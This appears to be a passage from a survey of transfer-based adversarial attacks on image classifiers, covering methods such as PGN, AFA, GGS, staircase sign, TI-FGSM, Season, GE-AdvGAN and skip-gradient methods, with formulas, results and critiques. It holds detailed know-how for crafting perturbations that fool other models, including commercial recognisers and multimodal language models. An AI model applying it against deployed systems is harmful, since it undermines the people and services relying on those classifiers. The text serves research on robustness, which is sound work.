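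With the settings in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), PGN repeats this for 20 random neighbours within three times the perturbation budget, so each step takes 40 gradients.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), from 2022, looks for the worst nearby point instead:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} L(x + n).$$

At each step, the attacker searches for a small change $n$ that lowers the surrogate's loss as much as possible, then takes the gradient at $x + n$ and uses it to raise the loss. With ten search steps, each attack step requires 11 gradients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps and began the search after the first 100, for a total of about 3,400 gradients per image. PGN used 400 gradients per image over its ten steps.

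Maximin expected flatness (MEF) aims to raise the lowest average loss among small regions around the image. It averages within each region so that a single unusual point has less influence on the update direction.

### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that both ways of measuring flatness can mislead. RAP measures differences in loss, which they call zeroth-order flatness, and can miss a steep drop if the search radius is too small. PGN measures the length of the gradient, which they call first-order flatness, and can end at a small flat patch with sharp changes in loss nearby. They call this second problem deceptive flatness and suspect that it makes the perturbation overfit the surrogate.

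The gradient measure shouldn't have this weakness if it is computed exactly. Over a given distance, the loss can't change by more than the largest gradient length times that distance, so if every gradient within the radius is short, the loss can't drop steeply there. But PGN samples only some of the gradients and can miss the long ones. Deceptive flatness therefore comes more from sampling, or from too small a radius, than from how the measure is defined.

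Their remedy, the adversarial flatness attack (AFA), penalises a weighted sum of both measures. For each random neighbour $x_0$ it computes four gradients: $g_0$ at $x_0$, $g_1$ slightly downhill from $x_0$, $g_2$ at a point displaced against the difference $g_1 - g_0$, and $g_3$ slightly downhill from there. Finite differences turn the objective into

$$g_0 + \lambda\left[\beta(g_1 - g_0) + (1-\beta)(g_3 - g_2)\right].$$

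In their tests, the average value of this vector turned negative after about seven steps. They took this as a sign that the attack had reversed direction, and added $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ to prevent it. A negative average doesn't show a reversal, since a negative entry only means that lowering that pixel raises the loss. But the addition changes the method a great deal. With their default values, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.0032$, the update becomes

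$$0.9984\,g_0 + 1.0016\,g_1 + 0.9984\,g_2 + 1.0016\,g_3.$$

The flatness terms change the weights by less than 0.2%, so in practice AFA averages four nearby gradients almost equally. It does this for each of 20 neighbours, using 80 gradients per step.

It still works well. The next table gives success rates for attacks crafted on Inception-v3, using 1,000 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. "Random neighbours" is MI-FGSM with the single gradient replaced by the mean gradient of 20 random neighbours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this version as the starting point for their ablation.

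| Attack | Gradients per step | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 11 | 84.5% | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Random neighbours | 20 | 79.9% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| PGN | 40 | 85.6% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| AFA | 80 | 89.9% | 56.7% | 50.9% |

RAP beats random neighbours on ResNet-50 but does far worse on the other two targets, despite using about seventeen times as many gradients in total. Among the other three attacks, success rises with the number of gradients, so AFA's lead over PGN may come partly from using more computation. AFA took 2.43 seconds per image, compared with 0.62 for random neighbours. But AFA improved only slightly beyond 13 neighbours, so adding more random neighbours might not have closed the gap. The comparison doesn't include random neighbours or PGN with 80 gradients.

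Two further results suggest that the choice of sampling points matters more than the flatness penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got the best transfer at intermediate values of $\beta$, but they report that the numbers of neighbours and steps affected success more than $\beta$ and $\lambda$ did. They also tried other finite-difference formulas. A central difference normally estimates a derivative more accurately than a forward difference when the loss is smooth and the step is small. But in attacks crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on ResMLP, a network without attention or convolutions, the central version succeeded on 67.5% of images and the forward version on 72.3%. If AFA worked by estimating the penalty's gradient, the more accurate formula should have done at least as well.

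Their theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It bounds the target's loss by the surrogate's loss, the flatness measure and the largest difference between the two models near the image. Flatness doesn't reduce that last term, and they don't estimate it. The proof also limits the Euclidean length of a random displacement to ξ, the sampling radius, but the attack lets each of the 268,203 pixel values change by up to ξ, which gives a typical length of about 299ξ.

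AFA's advantage varies with the surrogate. It beat PGN by one point, 48.7% to 47.7%, on attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, and by 84.1% to 79.8% on attacks transferred from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also attacked Baidu's commercial image recogniser and report a lead of at least five points, which could be as few as three of the 60 test images.

### Choosing where to sample

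Other methods use less computation by keeping the number of gradients fixed and changing where the attacker computes them. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object that methods such as PGN give up height to gain flatness, the same trade-off as in the two-peak example. They attribute the lost height to random sampling, which gives unstable gradient directions.

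Their method, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), places each sample in the direction of the gradient at the previous one:

$$\hat x_i = x_{t-1} + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}), \qquad g_i = \nabla_x L(\hat x_i, y).$$

Here $p_i$ is uniform noise of up to twice the budget, drawn separately for each pixel value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The noise sets how far each value moves in the direction given by the previous gradient. The attack then sums the 20 gradients, normalises the result and adds it to MI-FGSM's momentum sum. Each step computes 20 gradients, the same number as for random neighbours.

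Because random sampling and GGS use the same amount of computation, the ablation isolates the effect of where the samples lie. In attacks crafted on ResNet-50, random sampling fooled eight other models on an average of 63.7% of images, and GGS on 79.9%. The average fell to 58.8% when the accumulated sum of earlier gradients guided the samples instead of the latest gradient alone. Niu and colleagues explain that noisy early gradients then steer all the later samples and make them too similar. This is consistent with PI-FGSM's advantage over NI-FGSM, which also came from following the latest gradient instead of the accumulated one.

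The comparison with other methods again uses ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation limit of 16/255. It covers the same eight targets: two vision transformers, three ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained CNNs. The gradient counts are for each method's usual settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Average over eight targets | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 28.6% | 11.8% |
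| NI-FGSM | 1 | 31.1% | 12.9% |
| RAP | 11 | 46.1% | 22.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 48.1% | 31.3% |
| GRA | 21 | 70.5% | 45.3% |
| PGN | 40 | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| GGS | 20 | 79.9% | 60.2% |

Random sampling reaches 63.7%, well above VMI-FGSM's 48.1%, with almost the same number of gradients. This may be because averaging gradients around the current point works better than carrying over a correction from the previous point, although a difference in sampling radius could also contribute.

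In targeted attacks, GGS also succeeded more often on the ResNet-50 surrogate itself, at 90.7% of images compared with 49.5% for PGN and 67.7% for GRA. This supports the claim that PGN settles for maxima with lower loss. Targeted attacks still rarely transferred, with GGS succeeding on 28.6% of images against DenseNet-121 and 3.4% against ViT-B.

Averaging helps attacks transfer from CNNs to transformers and from transformers to CNNs. With ViT-B as the surrogate, GGS fooled ResNet-50 on 80.8% of images, compared with 69.3% for PGN and 41.7% for MI-FGSM. Niu and colleagues also tested five multimodal language models on images perturbed using an ensemble of three surrogates. On average, the models correctly classified 79.2% of the clean images, 56.8% of the images perturbed with PGN and 47.5% of those perturbed with GGS.

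These results don't fit the flatness argument well. PGN and AFA add gradients from points with lower loss, while GGS samples in the direction that raises the loss, and all three beat random sampling in at least one paper's tests. Niu and colleagues plot flatter loss surfaces around their perturbed images, but the plots don't establish that the flatness caused the transfer.

No test covered here compares GGS with AFA, and comparing figures across the two papers is unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that PGN run on Inception-v3 fools ViT-B/16 on 50.7% of images, while Niu and colleagues report 23.2% for their ViT-B. That gap of 27.5 points, for nominally the same attack, is larger than most of the differences between methods.

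### Integrated gradients

The integrated gradients described earlier average along a path from a starting image instead of around the current one. With $F$ for the network's output and $b$ for the starting image, the entry for pixel $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\left(b + \frac{k}{N}(x - b)\right).$$

Attacks use integrated gradients because a raw gradient can vanish where the output has levelled off. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as a pixel value goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At a pixel value of 2, the ordinary gradient is zero, as if the pixel didn't matter. The average gradient over the path from 0 to 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the pixel's full contribution.

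Ma and colleagues' attack, MIG (momentum integrated gradients), adds integrated gradients to MI-FGSM's momentum sum and computes 20 gradients per step. Their tests showed a large gain against a ViT but gave little evidence that integrated gradients are more similar across models.

The factor $x_i - b_i$ is never negative when the starting image is black, so it can't reverse the sign of the average gradient. It affects the attack mainly through the momentum sum, where it gives bright pixels more weight. Most of the difference between MIG and MI-FGSM must therefore come from averaging gradients over darkened copies of the image.

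Lin and colleagues had already found that such averaging helps even without integrated gradients. Their scale-invariant method averages gradients over five copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before. Multiplying pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 hardly changed the average loss of four CNNs, so the copies act somewhat like slightly different models that give similar answers. For attacks crafted on Inception-v3, adding the copies to NI-FGSM raised the success rate against Inception-v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%, using five gradients per step. Darkened copies could also explain much of MIG's gain.

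MuMoDIG (multiple monotonic diversified integrated gradients), from 2025, replaces the single path with several varied ones, along each of which the pixel values move steadily in one direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it with 20 gradients per step and turned off its input transformations to match the other attacks. From Inception-v3, it fooled ResNet-50 on 74.0% of images and ViT-B/16 on 30.7%. Using random neighbours, with the same number of gradients, raised these rates to 79.9% and 46.0%. The full version of MuMoDIG may do better, but in this test gradients from the integration path were less useful than those from the area around the image.

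## Reweighting pixels and frequencies before the update

An attacker can modify a single gradient instead of averaging several, by changing how far individual pixels move or by treating the gradient's coarse and fine patterns differently.

### Restoring magnitudes to the sign step

The cosine between the three-pixel gradient $g$ = (0.8, −0.05, 0.02) and its signs is about 0.63. In *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found a similar average, 0.64, for gradients from an ensemble of three CNNs on 1,000 images. They regard the difference in direction between a gradient and its signs as an error in the attack.

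For the surrogate, no step within a max-norm limit is better than the sign step under a linear approximation of the loss. Using the gradient's magnitudes can therefore help only against the target, and only if the surrogate's large gradient entries are more likely to have the right sign for the target or tend to fall on pixels that also matter to it.

The staircase sign method sorts the pixel values by the size of their gradient and divides them into $K$ equal groups. The group with the smallest gradients gets the weight $1/K$, the next $3/K$, and so on up to $(2K-1)/K$. The update is then

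$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot W\right\}.$$

The weights average 1, so the pixels move the same total distance before clipping as they would with plain signs. With the usual $K = 64$, the weights range from 0.016 to 1.98.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the sorting with a formula:

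$$\mathrm{rescale}(g) = c\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot\sigma\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logarithm spreads out the many tiny entries, the standardisation centres them on zero, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. With $c = 2$, an entry of typical size gets a weight near 1. Han and colleagues illustrate the formula with the gradient (0.8, 0.00000001), which becomes (1.46, 0.54). This example doesn't show how the weights depend on the entries' relative sizes, because standardising two unequal numbers always gives 1 and −1, so (0.8, 0.79) would also become (1.46, 0.54). The relative sizes affect the weights only when there are three or more entries.

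The next table applies each rule to the three-pixel gradient. The last column gives the approximate change in the loss of the earlier target, whose gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3).

| Rule | Weights | Cosine with surrogate's gradient | Change in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Staircase, $K = 3$ | 1.67, 1, 0.33 | 0.88 | −0.13ε |
| Log-sigmoid, $c = 2$ | 1.60, 0.81, 0.55 | 0.89 | 0 |

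Both rules follow the surrogate's gradient more closely, but neither helps in this example, because the surrogate's largest gradient entry is at the pixel that matters least to the target. The gradients of real CNNs seem to be more alike than this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the update and the raw gradient of a CNN left out of the ensemble. It was 37.8% higher on average with staircase weights than with plain signs, so one CNN's gradient magnitudes give some information about another's.

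Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested mainly targeted attacks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 20 steps, on ensembles of three CNNs with a fourth held out. Staircase weights raised the average success rate on the held-out model from 0.8% to 2.8% for I-FGSM, and from 10.5% to 21.4% for an attack that randomly resizes the image. The rate for MI-FGSM barely changed, from 3.6% to 3.8%. They suggest that with momentum the update direction varies too little for the weights to help, but an attack with both momentum and resizing still gained almost six percentage points.

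Part of the improvement comes from a stronger attack on the surrogates. In one test with an ensemble of eight models, some of them adversarially trained, staircase weights raised success on the ensemble from 56.1% to 77.5% and on the held-out models from 12.1% to 29.6%. Step size may be one reason. With plain sign steps of ε/20, a pixel reaches the limit in 20 steps only if every step goes the same way, while a weight near 2 lets the most important pixels reach it even after early steps in the wrong direction.

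### Rescaling without the extra sampling

Han and colleagues' full attack, SMI-FGRM, combines the log-sigmoid rule with momentum and a sampling scheme. At each step, it starts at the current image and makes 12 random moves, each from the neighbour reached by the previous one. It averages the gradients at the starting image and the 12 neighbours. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, SMI-FGRM fooled Inception-v4 on 82.0% of images, compared with 44.3% for MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM used only one gradient per step.

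An ablation without momentum separates the two parts. The table averages its results for Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with a limit of 16/255.

| Update | Gradients per step | Three ordinary CNNs | Three adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 18.8% | 4.1% |
| Rescaling | 1 | 27.5% | 6.3% |
| Sign with sampling | 13 | 38.9% | 18.5% |
| Rescaling with sampling | 13 | 54.8% | 25.7% |

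Sampling alone adds 20 points against ordinary CNNs, and rescaling alone adds about nine. Rescaling adds 16 points when the attack also averages its gradients, probably because averaging makes the magnitudes more reliable.

Rescaling helps less when the attack is already strong. When Han and colleagues added it to an attack that already used momentum, sampling and three input transformations, average success rose from 90.8% to 91.5% against ordinary CNNs and from 83.1% to 84.5% against adversarially trained ones. The attack had little room to improve against the ordinary CNNs, but more against the adversarially trained ones.

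Han and colleagues also compared the two rules, using momentum and the transformations but no sampling. Against ordinary CNNs, plain signs succeeded on 79.5% of images, the staircase on 81.4% and the log-sigmoid rule on 82.2%. Against adversarially trained CNNs, the staircase was slightly ahead, with 61.2% to the log-sigmoid rule's 60.4%. Han and colleagues prefer their own log-sigmoid rule because it needs no sorting, though Zhang, Zhu and colleagues consider the computation for sorting negligible next to a forward and backward pass.

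The scale $c$ affects success more than the choice of rule does. Raising $c$ from 2 to 5 increased success against ordinary CNNs to 83.0% but reduced it against adversarially trained CNNs to 46.4%, below the 57.2% for plain signs. A larger $c$ makes every step longer, so more pixels hit the limit and are clipped. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to this clipping.

### Blurring the gradient

The rules above weight each pixel by its own gradient, whereas TI-FGSM, the translation-invariant attack, also uses the gradients of neighbouring pixels. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* to attack defended models, which in their visualisations rely on different regions of the image from ordinary models. A perturbation fitted to one image on one surrogate depends on exactly which regions that surrogate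 relies on. They reasoned that a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image should depend less on those exact regions.

Let $T_{ij}$ shift an image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, and let $w_{ij}$ be weights that add up to 1. The attacker raises the average loss $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} L(T_{ij}(x), y)$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla L\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\right).$$

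In words, the attacker computes the gradient on each shifted image, shifts it back and averages the results. Shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction would need 225 gradients per step. Dong, Pang and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient on a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as on the original. Replacing all 225 gradients with the original one gives

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla L\big|_{x}\right) = W * \nabla L\big|_{x},$$

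where $*$ is convolution and $W$ is a 15 × 15 grid of the weights. This is a blur of one gradient, and the attacker takes the sign afterwards.

The assumption requires more than the translation invariance of CNNs, which they use to justify it. They show that the loss changes smoothly when the image moves by up to 10 pixels. But if the loss were exactly the same for every shift, the gradient would move with the image, so shifting 225 gradients back and averaging them would return the original gradient without any blur. The convolution matches the average over shifted images only if the gradient pattern stays in place while the image moves. The two methods therefore change the gradient differently, which fits the finding of Li and colleagues that real shifts work better.

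A blur removes high spatial frequencies, the patterns in which the gradient alternates over a few pixels. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, a gradient that runs +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes zero, while a constant one doesn't change. If the three example pixels lie side by side with zeros around them, the same weights turn (0.8, −0.05, 0.02) into (0.3875, 0.18, −0.0025). The second pixel takes the sign of its large neighbour, which is the right sign for the target, and the third flips to the wrong sign. The target's loss now rises by 0.2ε instead of staying the same. In a full image, neighbouring pixels move together, so the perturbation looks smoother.

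Dong, Pang and colleagues attacked eight defences. Three were adversarially trained CNNs, and most of the others cleaned or transformed the image before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 14.5%, and blurring the gradient with a Gaussian kernel raised this to 29.5%. A linear kernel did about as well (29.9%), and a uniform one, which weights distant pixels as heavily as near ones, did slightly worse (26.8%). Success rose with kernel size up to 15 × 15 and then levelled off. With four surrogates and random resizing, the blur raised the average from 62% to 82%.

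Dong, Pang and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel for undefended targets because they reasoned that undefended models rely on similar image regions. They report improvement in most cases. The best amount of blur therefore depends on whether the target is defended, which the attacker may not know.

### Passing the excess to neighbouring pixels

*Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces another way to make neighbouring pixels change together, which starts from the perturbation budget. Its attack, PI-FGSM, is unrelated to the look-ahead attack of the same name.

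The patch-wise attack multiplies every step by an amplification factor, often 10. With a budget of 16 levels and ten steps, each step then moves a pixel 16 levels instead of 1.6, and a second step in the same direction would take it to 32. Ordinary clipping discards the excess. The patch-wise attack keeps a running total of each pixel's amplified steps and uses a uniform kernel to average the excess over a small square of pixels. It then moves each pixel a fixed distance in the direction given by the average's sign, and clips the image last.

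Suppose the running totals of three neighbouring pixels are +24, −4 and +20, and the budget is 16. The excesses are 8, 0 and 4, so the average around the middle pixel is positive and the attack pushes that pixel up, against its own gradient. Only the sign of the excess reaches the neighbours, so an excess of 1 level has the same effect as one of 12. Neighbours have no influence until some pixel exceeds its budget, whereas a blur of the gradient affects every pixel from the first step.

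In targeted tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the patch-wise attack fooled the held-out CNN on 14.4% of images on average, compared with 0.8% for I-FGSM and 3.6% for MI-FGSM. Staircase weights raised this to 19.8%. The patch-wise attack is sensitive to its settings. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) reports that the best amplification factor against ordinary models was 20 for most surrogates, and that widening the kernel from 3 to 5 pixels cut success against a ResNet-50 by about 20.2%.

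### Splitting the gradient by frequency

In *Season* (August 2026), Wang, Gao and Xu proposed handling the coarse and fine parts of the gradient separately to improve transfer from CNNs to vision transformers (ViTs). They measured the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the gradient as 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a ViT-B/16. They connected this with earlier findings that CNNs rely on local texture and ViTs more on overall shape, and concluded that a CNN's raw gradient adds too much fine noise to fool a ViT.

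The measurement covers only one model of each kind. A ratio of 1.75 means that 64% of the energy is in the high frequencies, and a ratio of 0.88 means that 47% is, so the ViT's gradient also has plenty of fine detail. The ratio also doesn't show whether the two models' gradients agree in sign at either scale, which determines whether a step transfers.

Season wraps around a base attack and works as follows:

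1. Before the attack, one backward pass on the clean image gives each pixel a saliency score, the average size of its gradient over the three colours. The 15% of pixels with the lowest scores form a mask, which should mostly cover background.
2. At each step, a small Gaussian blur (5 × 5, with a standard deviation of one pixel) gives the coarse part of the gradient. Subtracting this from the gradient leaves the fine part.
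3. The attack multiplies the fine part by 0.7 outside the mask and by 1 inside it.
4. Each part has its own momentum sum, takes its own sign steps and builds up its own perturbation.
5. The attack removes from the fine perturbation whatever points along the coarse one, adds the two, and clips the result to the budget.

Step 5 is an orthogonal projection. With $\delta^L$ for the coarse perturbation and $\delta^H$ for the fine one,

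$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H - c\,\delta^L, \qquad c = \frac{\delta^H\cdot\delta^L}{\lVert\delta^L\rVert^2}.$$

If the coarse part is (1, 1) and the fine part is (1, 0), then $c$ is ½ and the projection leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1).

Wang, Gao and Xu present the projection as a way to keep fine noise from corrupting the coarse structure. But the image receives the sum of the two parts, and

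$$\delta^L + \hat\delta^H = (1-c)\,\delta^L + \delta^H.$$

In the example, the sum is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 1), which is the same as keeping the fine part whole and halving the coarse part. The projection is meant to protect the coarse structure, but it reduces that structure's share of the sum whenever the two parts point partly in the same direction.

A different problem with the mask is that the sign step discards its scaling. The mask multiplies a pixel's fine gradient by the same positive number at every step, so the pixel's momentum sum is multiplied by that number too and keeps its sign. Under the published equations, the mask can affect the update only through the normalisation of each part, and only if the normalisation comes after the masking.

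It contributes more than that in the ablation. The ablation used MI-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,024 images, so one percentage point is about ten images.

| Version | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 89.5% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Mask only | 89.7% | 31.0% | 40.9% | 53.8% |
| Split only | 89.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 54.8% |
| Split and mask | 91.8% | 34.8% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
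| Split and projection | 91.4% | 36.1% | 41.6% | 56.4% |
| All three | 93.2% | 35.1% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

The split gives the largest gain on the ViT, at four points. Adding the mask to the split raises success on ResNet-101 by 2.2 points. This is hard to reconcile with the equations, so the code may apply the mask differently. The full version does slightly worse on the ViT than the version without the mask.

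The split also changes the step size. Before projection, a pixel moves twice as far as it would without the split if its coarse and fine signs agree, and doesn't move if they differ. This resembles a crude form of staircase weighting, except that step size depends on agreement between the two scales instead of gradient magnitude. The ablation doesn't test MI-FGSM with longer or weighted steps, so it doesn't establish that separating the frequencies caused the four-point gain.

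### Does fine detail help or hurt?

TI-FGSM removes high frequencies and Season preserves them, yet both improve transfer in their own tests. These results are compatible because the targets differ. Dong, Pang and colleagues report their large gains with TI-FGSM on defended models, several of which filter the image before classifying it, while Wang, Gao and Xu used Season to attack only undefended models.

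The explanations are harder to reconcile. If attacks fail to fool ViTs because of fine noise from a CNN, blurring that noise away should help. In tests by Wang, Gao and Xu, TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient, fooled ViT-B/16 on 29.3% of images, the same rate as MI-FGSM, which does not. On ResNet-101, TI-FGSM succeeded on 75.2% of images, compared with 90.4% for MI-FGSM. Fine detail therefore seems useful against ordinary CNNs, but removing it did not help against this ViT.

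Wang, Gao and Xu call Season and smoothing complementary because adding Season to TI-FGSM raised its average success from 53.5% to 69.0%. Season may instead be partly undoing the blur, since it splits the blurred gradient again, rescales the faint fine part, and gives it sign steps as large as those of the coarse part. Testing Season on defended models would help settle this. TI-FGSM's blur helps most on those models, so recovering fine detail there should help less or even hurt.

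### Editing the gradient that trains a generator

All these edits change the gradient for one image at a time. An attacker can instead train a generator network $G$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ in a single forward pass. AdvGAN (2018) trains such a generator with a three-part loss that rewards fooling the surrogate, rewards images that a second network classifies as real, and limits the size of the perturbation.

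The surrogate's input gradient comes in through the first part. With $W_G$ for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial W_G} = \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial (x + G(x))}\cdot\frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial W_G}.$$

The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image, the same kind of vector that I-FGSM computes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, cut it out and put an edited gradient in its place:

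$$ge = -\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(x_{f_i}, y)\right).$$

Each $x_{f_i}$ is a copy of the perturbed image with altered frequencies. To make one, the attacker adds a little noise, rewrites the image as a sum of cosine waves (the discrete cosine transform), multiplies each wave's strength by a random number around 1, and transforms back. The edit is thus an average over nearby images, with the neighbours drawn in frequency space. The minus sign is there because training lowers its loss, while the attack has to raise the surrogate's. In code, the attacker can treat $ge$ as a constant and use its product with the perturbed image as the loss. (The published formula for that loss has a second minus sign, which would reverse the attack and is probably a slip.)

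Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, GE-AdvGAN fooled three other ordinary CNNs on 84.7% of images on average and three adversarially trained ones on 77.3%. AdvGAN reached 33.6% and 41.5%, and MI-FGSM 38.1% and 12.9%. The comparison with AdvGAN overstates the benefit of the gradient edit, since AdvGAN fooled its own surrogate on only 54.7% of images, compared with 95.9% for GE-AdvGAN. Much of the improvement may come from the generator training properly. GE-AdvGAN's perturbations changed pixel values by 13.9 levels on average, with a limit of 16. Zhu and colleagues don't give this figure for MI-FGSM, so some of GE-AdvGAN's lead over it may come from larger perturbations.

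The generator's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it needs no gradients, and it perturbed 2,217.7 images per second, compared with 7.4 for MI-FGSM. These figures exclude training, which ran for 60 epochs and averaged ten surrogate gradients for each edited gradient.

Any attack that produces a gradient could supply the replacement. In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried twelve attacks, including momentum, random resizing, shifted images and integrated gradients. The best was a frequency-based attack that also searches for points where the surrogate's loss is flat and starts from them. They call the version that uses this attack GE-AdvGAN++ and report that it beats GE-AdvGAN by an average of 5.9 points over five surrogates.

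Most of that average comes from one surrogate, MaxViT-T, a transformer that also contains convolutions. With it, success against seven CNNs rose from 48.7% to 69.0%, while the gains with the four CNN surrogates were between 0.9 and 5.7 points. Jin and colleagues also found that gradients from attacks on internal features or attributions, including integrated gradients, transferred worse through the generator than on their own. The drop was slight with CNN surrogates and large with MaxViT-T.

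## Changing how gradients flow back through convolutional networks

The edits covered so far start from an input gradient that the backward pass has already computed. Other edits change the backward pass itself, at the surrogate's residual branches, ReLUs or max-pooling layers.

### Favouring the skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced the skip gradient method (SGM), which weakens the gradient that passes through residual branches. For a network with $n$ residual blocks, the chain rule gives one factor per block, and SGM adds a number γ to each factor:

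$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_n}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\gamma f_i'\right)\right]\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

Here $f_i'$ is the derivative of the branch in block $i$, $z_0$ is the input to the first block and $z_n$ is the output of the last. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. A γ below 1 multiplies the weight of a route through $k$ branches by $\gamma^k$ and leaves the route that uses only skip connections unchanged.

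Suppose three blocks have branch derivatives of 0.5, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the product is 1.5 × 2 × 3 = 9. The all-skip route and the route through all three branches each contribute 1, or 11%. With γ = 0.5, the product is 1.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.75. The all-skip route still contributes 1, which is now 27%, but the route through all three branches contributes only 0.125, or 3%.

Every number in this example is positive, so the sign of the total stays the same. In a real network, each route contributes a vector, and the contributions of two routes can have opposite signs at the same pixel. If the all-skip route contributes −0.2 at some pixel and a route through one branch contributes +0.3, the raw gradient is +0.1. With γ = 0.5, it becomes −0.05, so the attack changes the pixel's value in the opposite direction.

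The idea came from an experiment on the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues passed the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual branch at each block, then used it to attack a VGG19 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Attacks using the ordinary gradient fooled the VGG19 on 52.52% of images, compared with 62.10% when the gradient skipped the last two branches. Skipping every branch would leave the gradient with very little information about the image.

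With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and ten steps, PGD fooled six other CNNs on an average of 32.1% of images. The average was 54.9% for MI-FGSM, 59.0% for an attack with random resizing, and 62.4% for PGD with SGM. Against three adversarially trained CNNs, SGM raised PGD's average from 10.1% to 26.5%. TI-FGSM did better, at 43.1%, and combining it with SGM raised the average to 49.8%.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on γ. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, it was 26.6% with the ordinary gradient, 44.8% with γ = 0.5 and 57.2% with γ = 0.2. DenseNet surrogates worked best with γ at about 0.5. Wu and colleagues found that the best value depends much more on the surrogate than on the target, so an attacker can tune γ by attacking a second model of their own.

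They also report that surrogates with more skip connections produce more transferable attacks. This holds within each of their three families of networks, where the models with more skip connections are also deeper. The pattern is less clear across families. With γ = 0.5, attacks generated on ResNet-34, which has 16 residual blocks, fooled Inception-v3 on 43.4% of images, while those generated on ResNet-101, which has 33 blocks, fooled it on 38.4%.

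### Short routes in other architectures

*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) extended SGM to other networks. A transformer block has two skip connections, so its factor becomes $(1+\gamma M')(1+\gamma A')$, where $M'$ and $A'$ are the derivatives of the MLP and attention parts.

Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks has parallel paths of different lengths. In the version that Wang, Mo and colleagues describe, two of the four paths contain one convolution, one contains two and one contains three. They multiply the gradient by γ at every convolution, which gives the paths weights of γ, γ, γ² and γ³. A common factor doesn't change the result of the sign step, so these weights are equivalent to 1, 1, γ and γ².

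The next table gives success rates for PGD without and with SGM, using γ = 0.6, ten steps and a limit of 16/255. ConViT-B and TNT-S are vision transformers.

| Surrogate | VGG16 | Inception-v4 | ConViT-B | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% → 58.7% | 13.7% → 27.0% | 2.8% → 7.9% | 13.3% → 23.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 29.7% → 45.4% | 29.6% → 44.9% | 2.1% → 3.6% | 10.0% → 17.2% |
| ViT-B | 16.3% → 21.0% | 7.6% → 9.1% | 17.1% → 22.7% | 26.0% → 32.6% |

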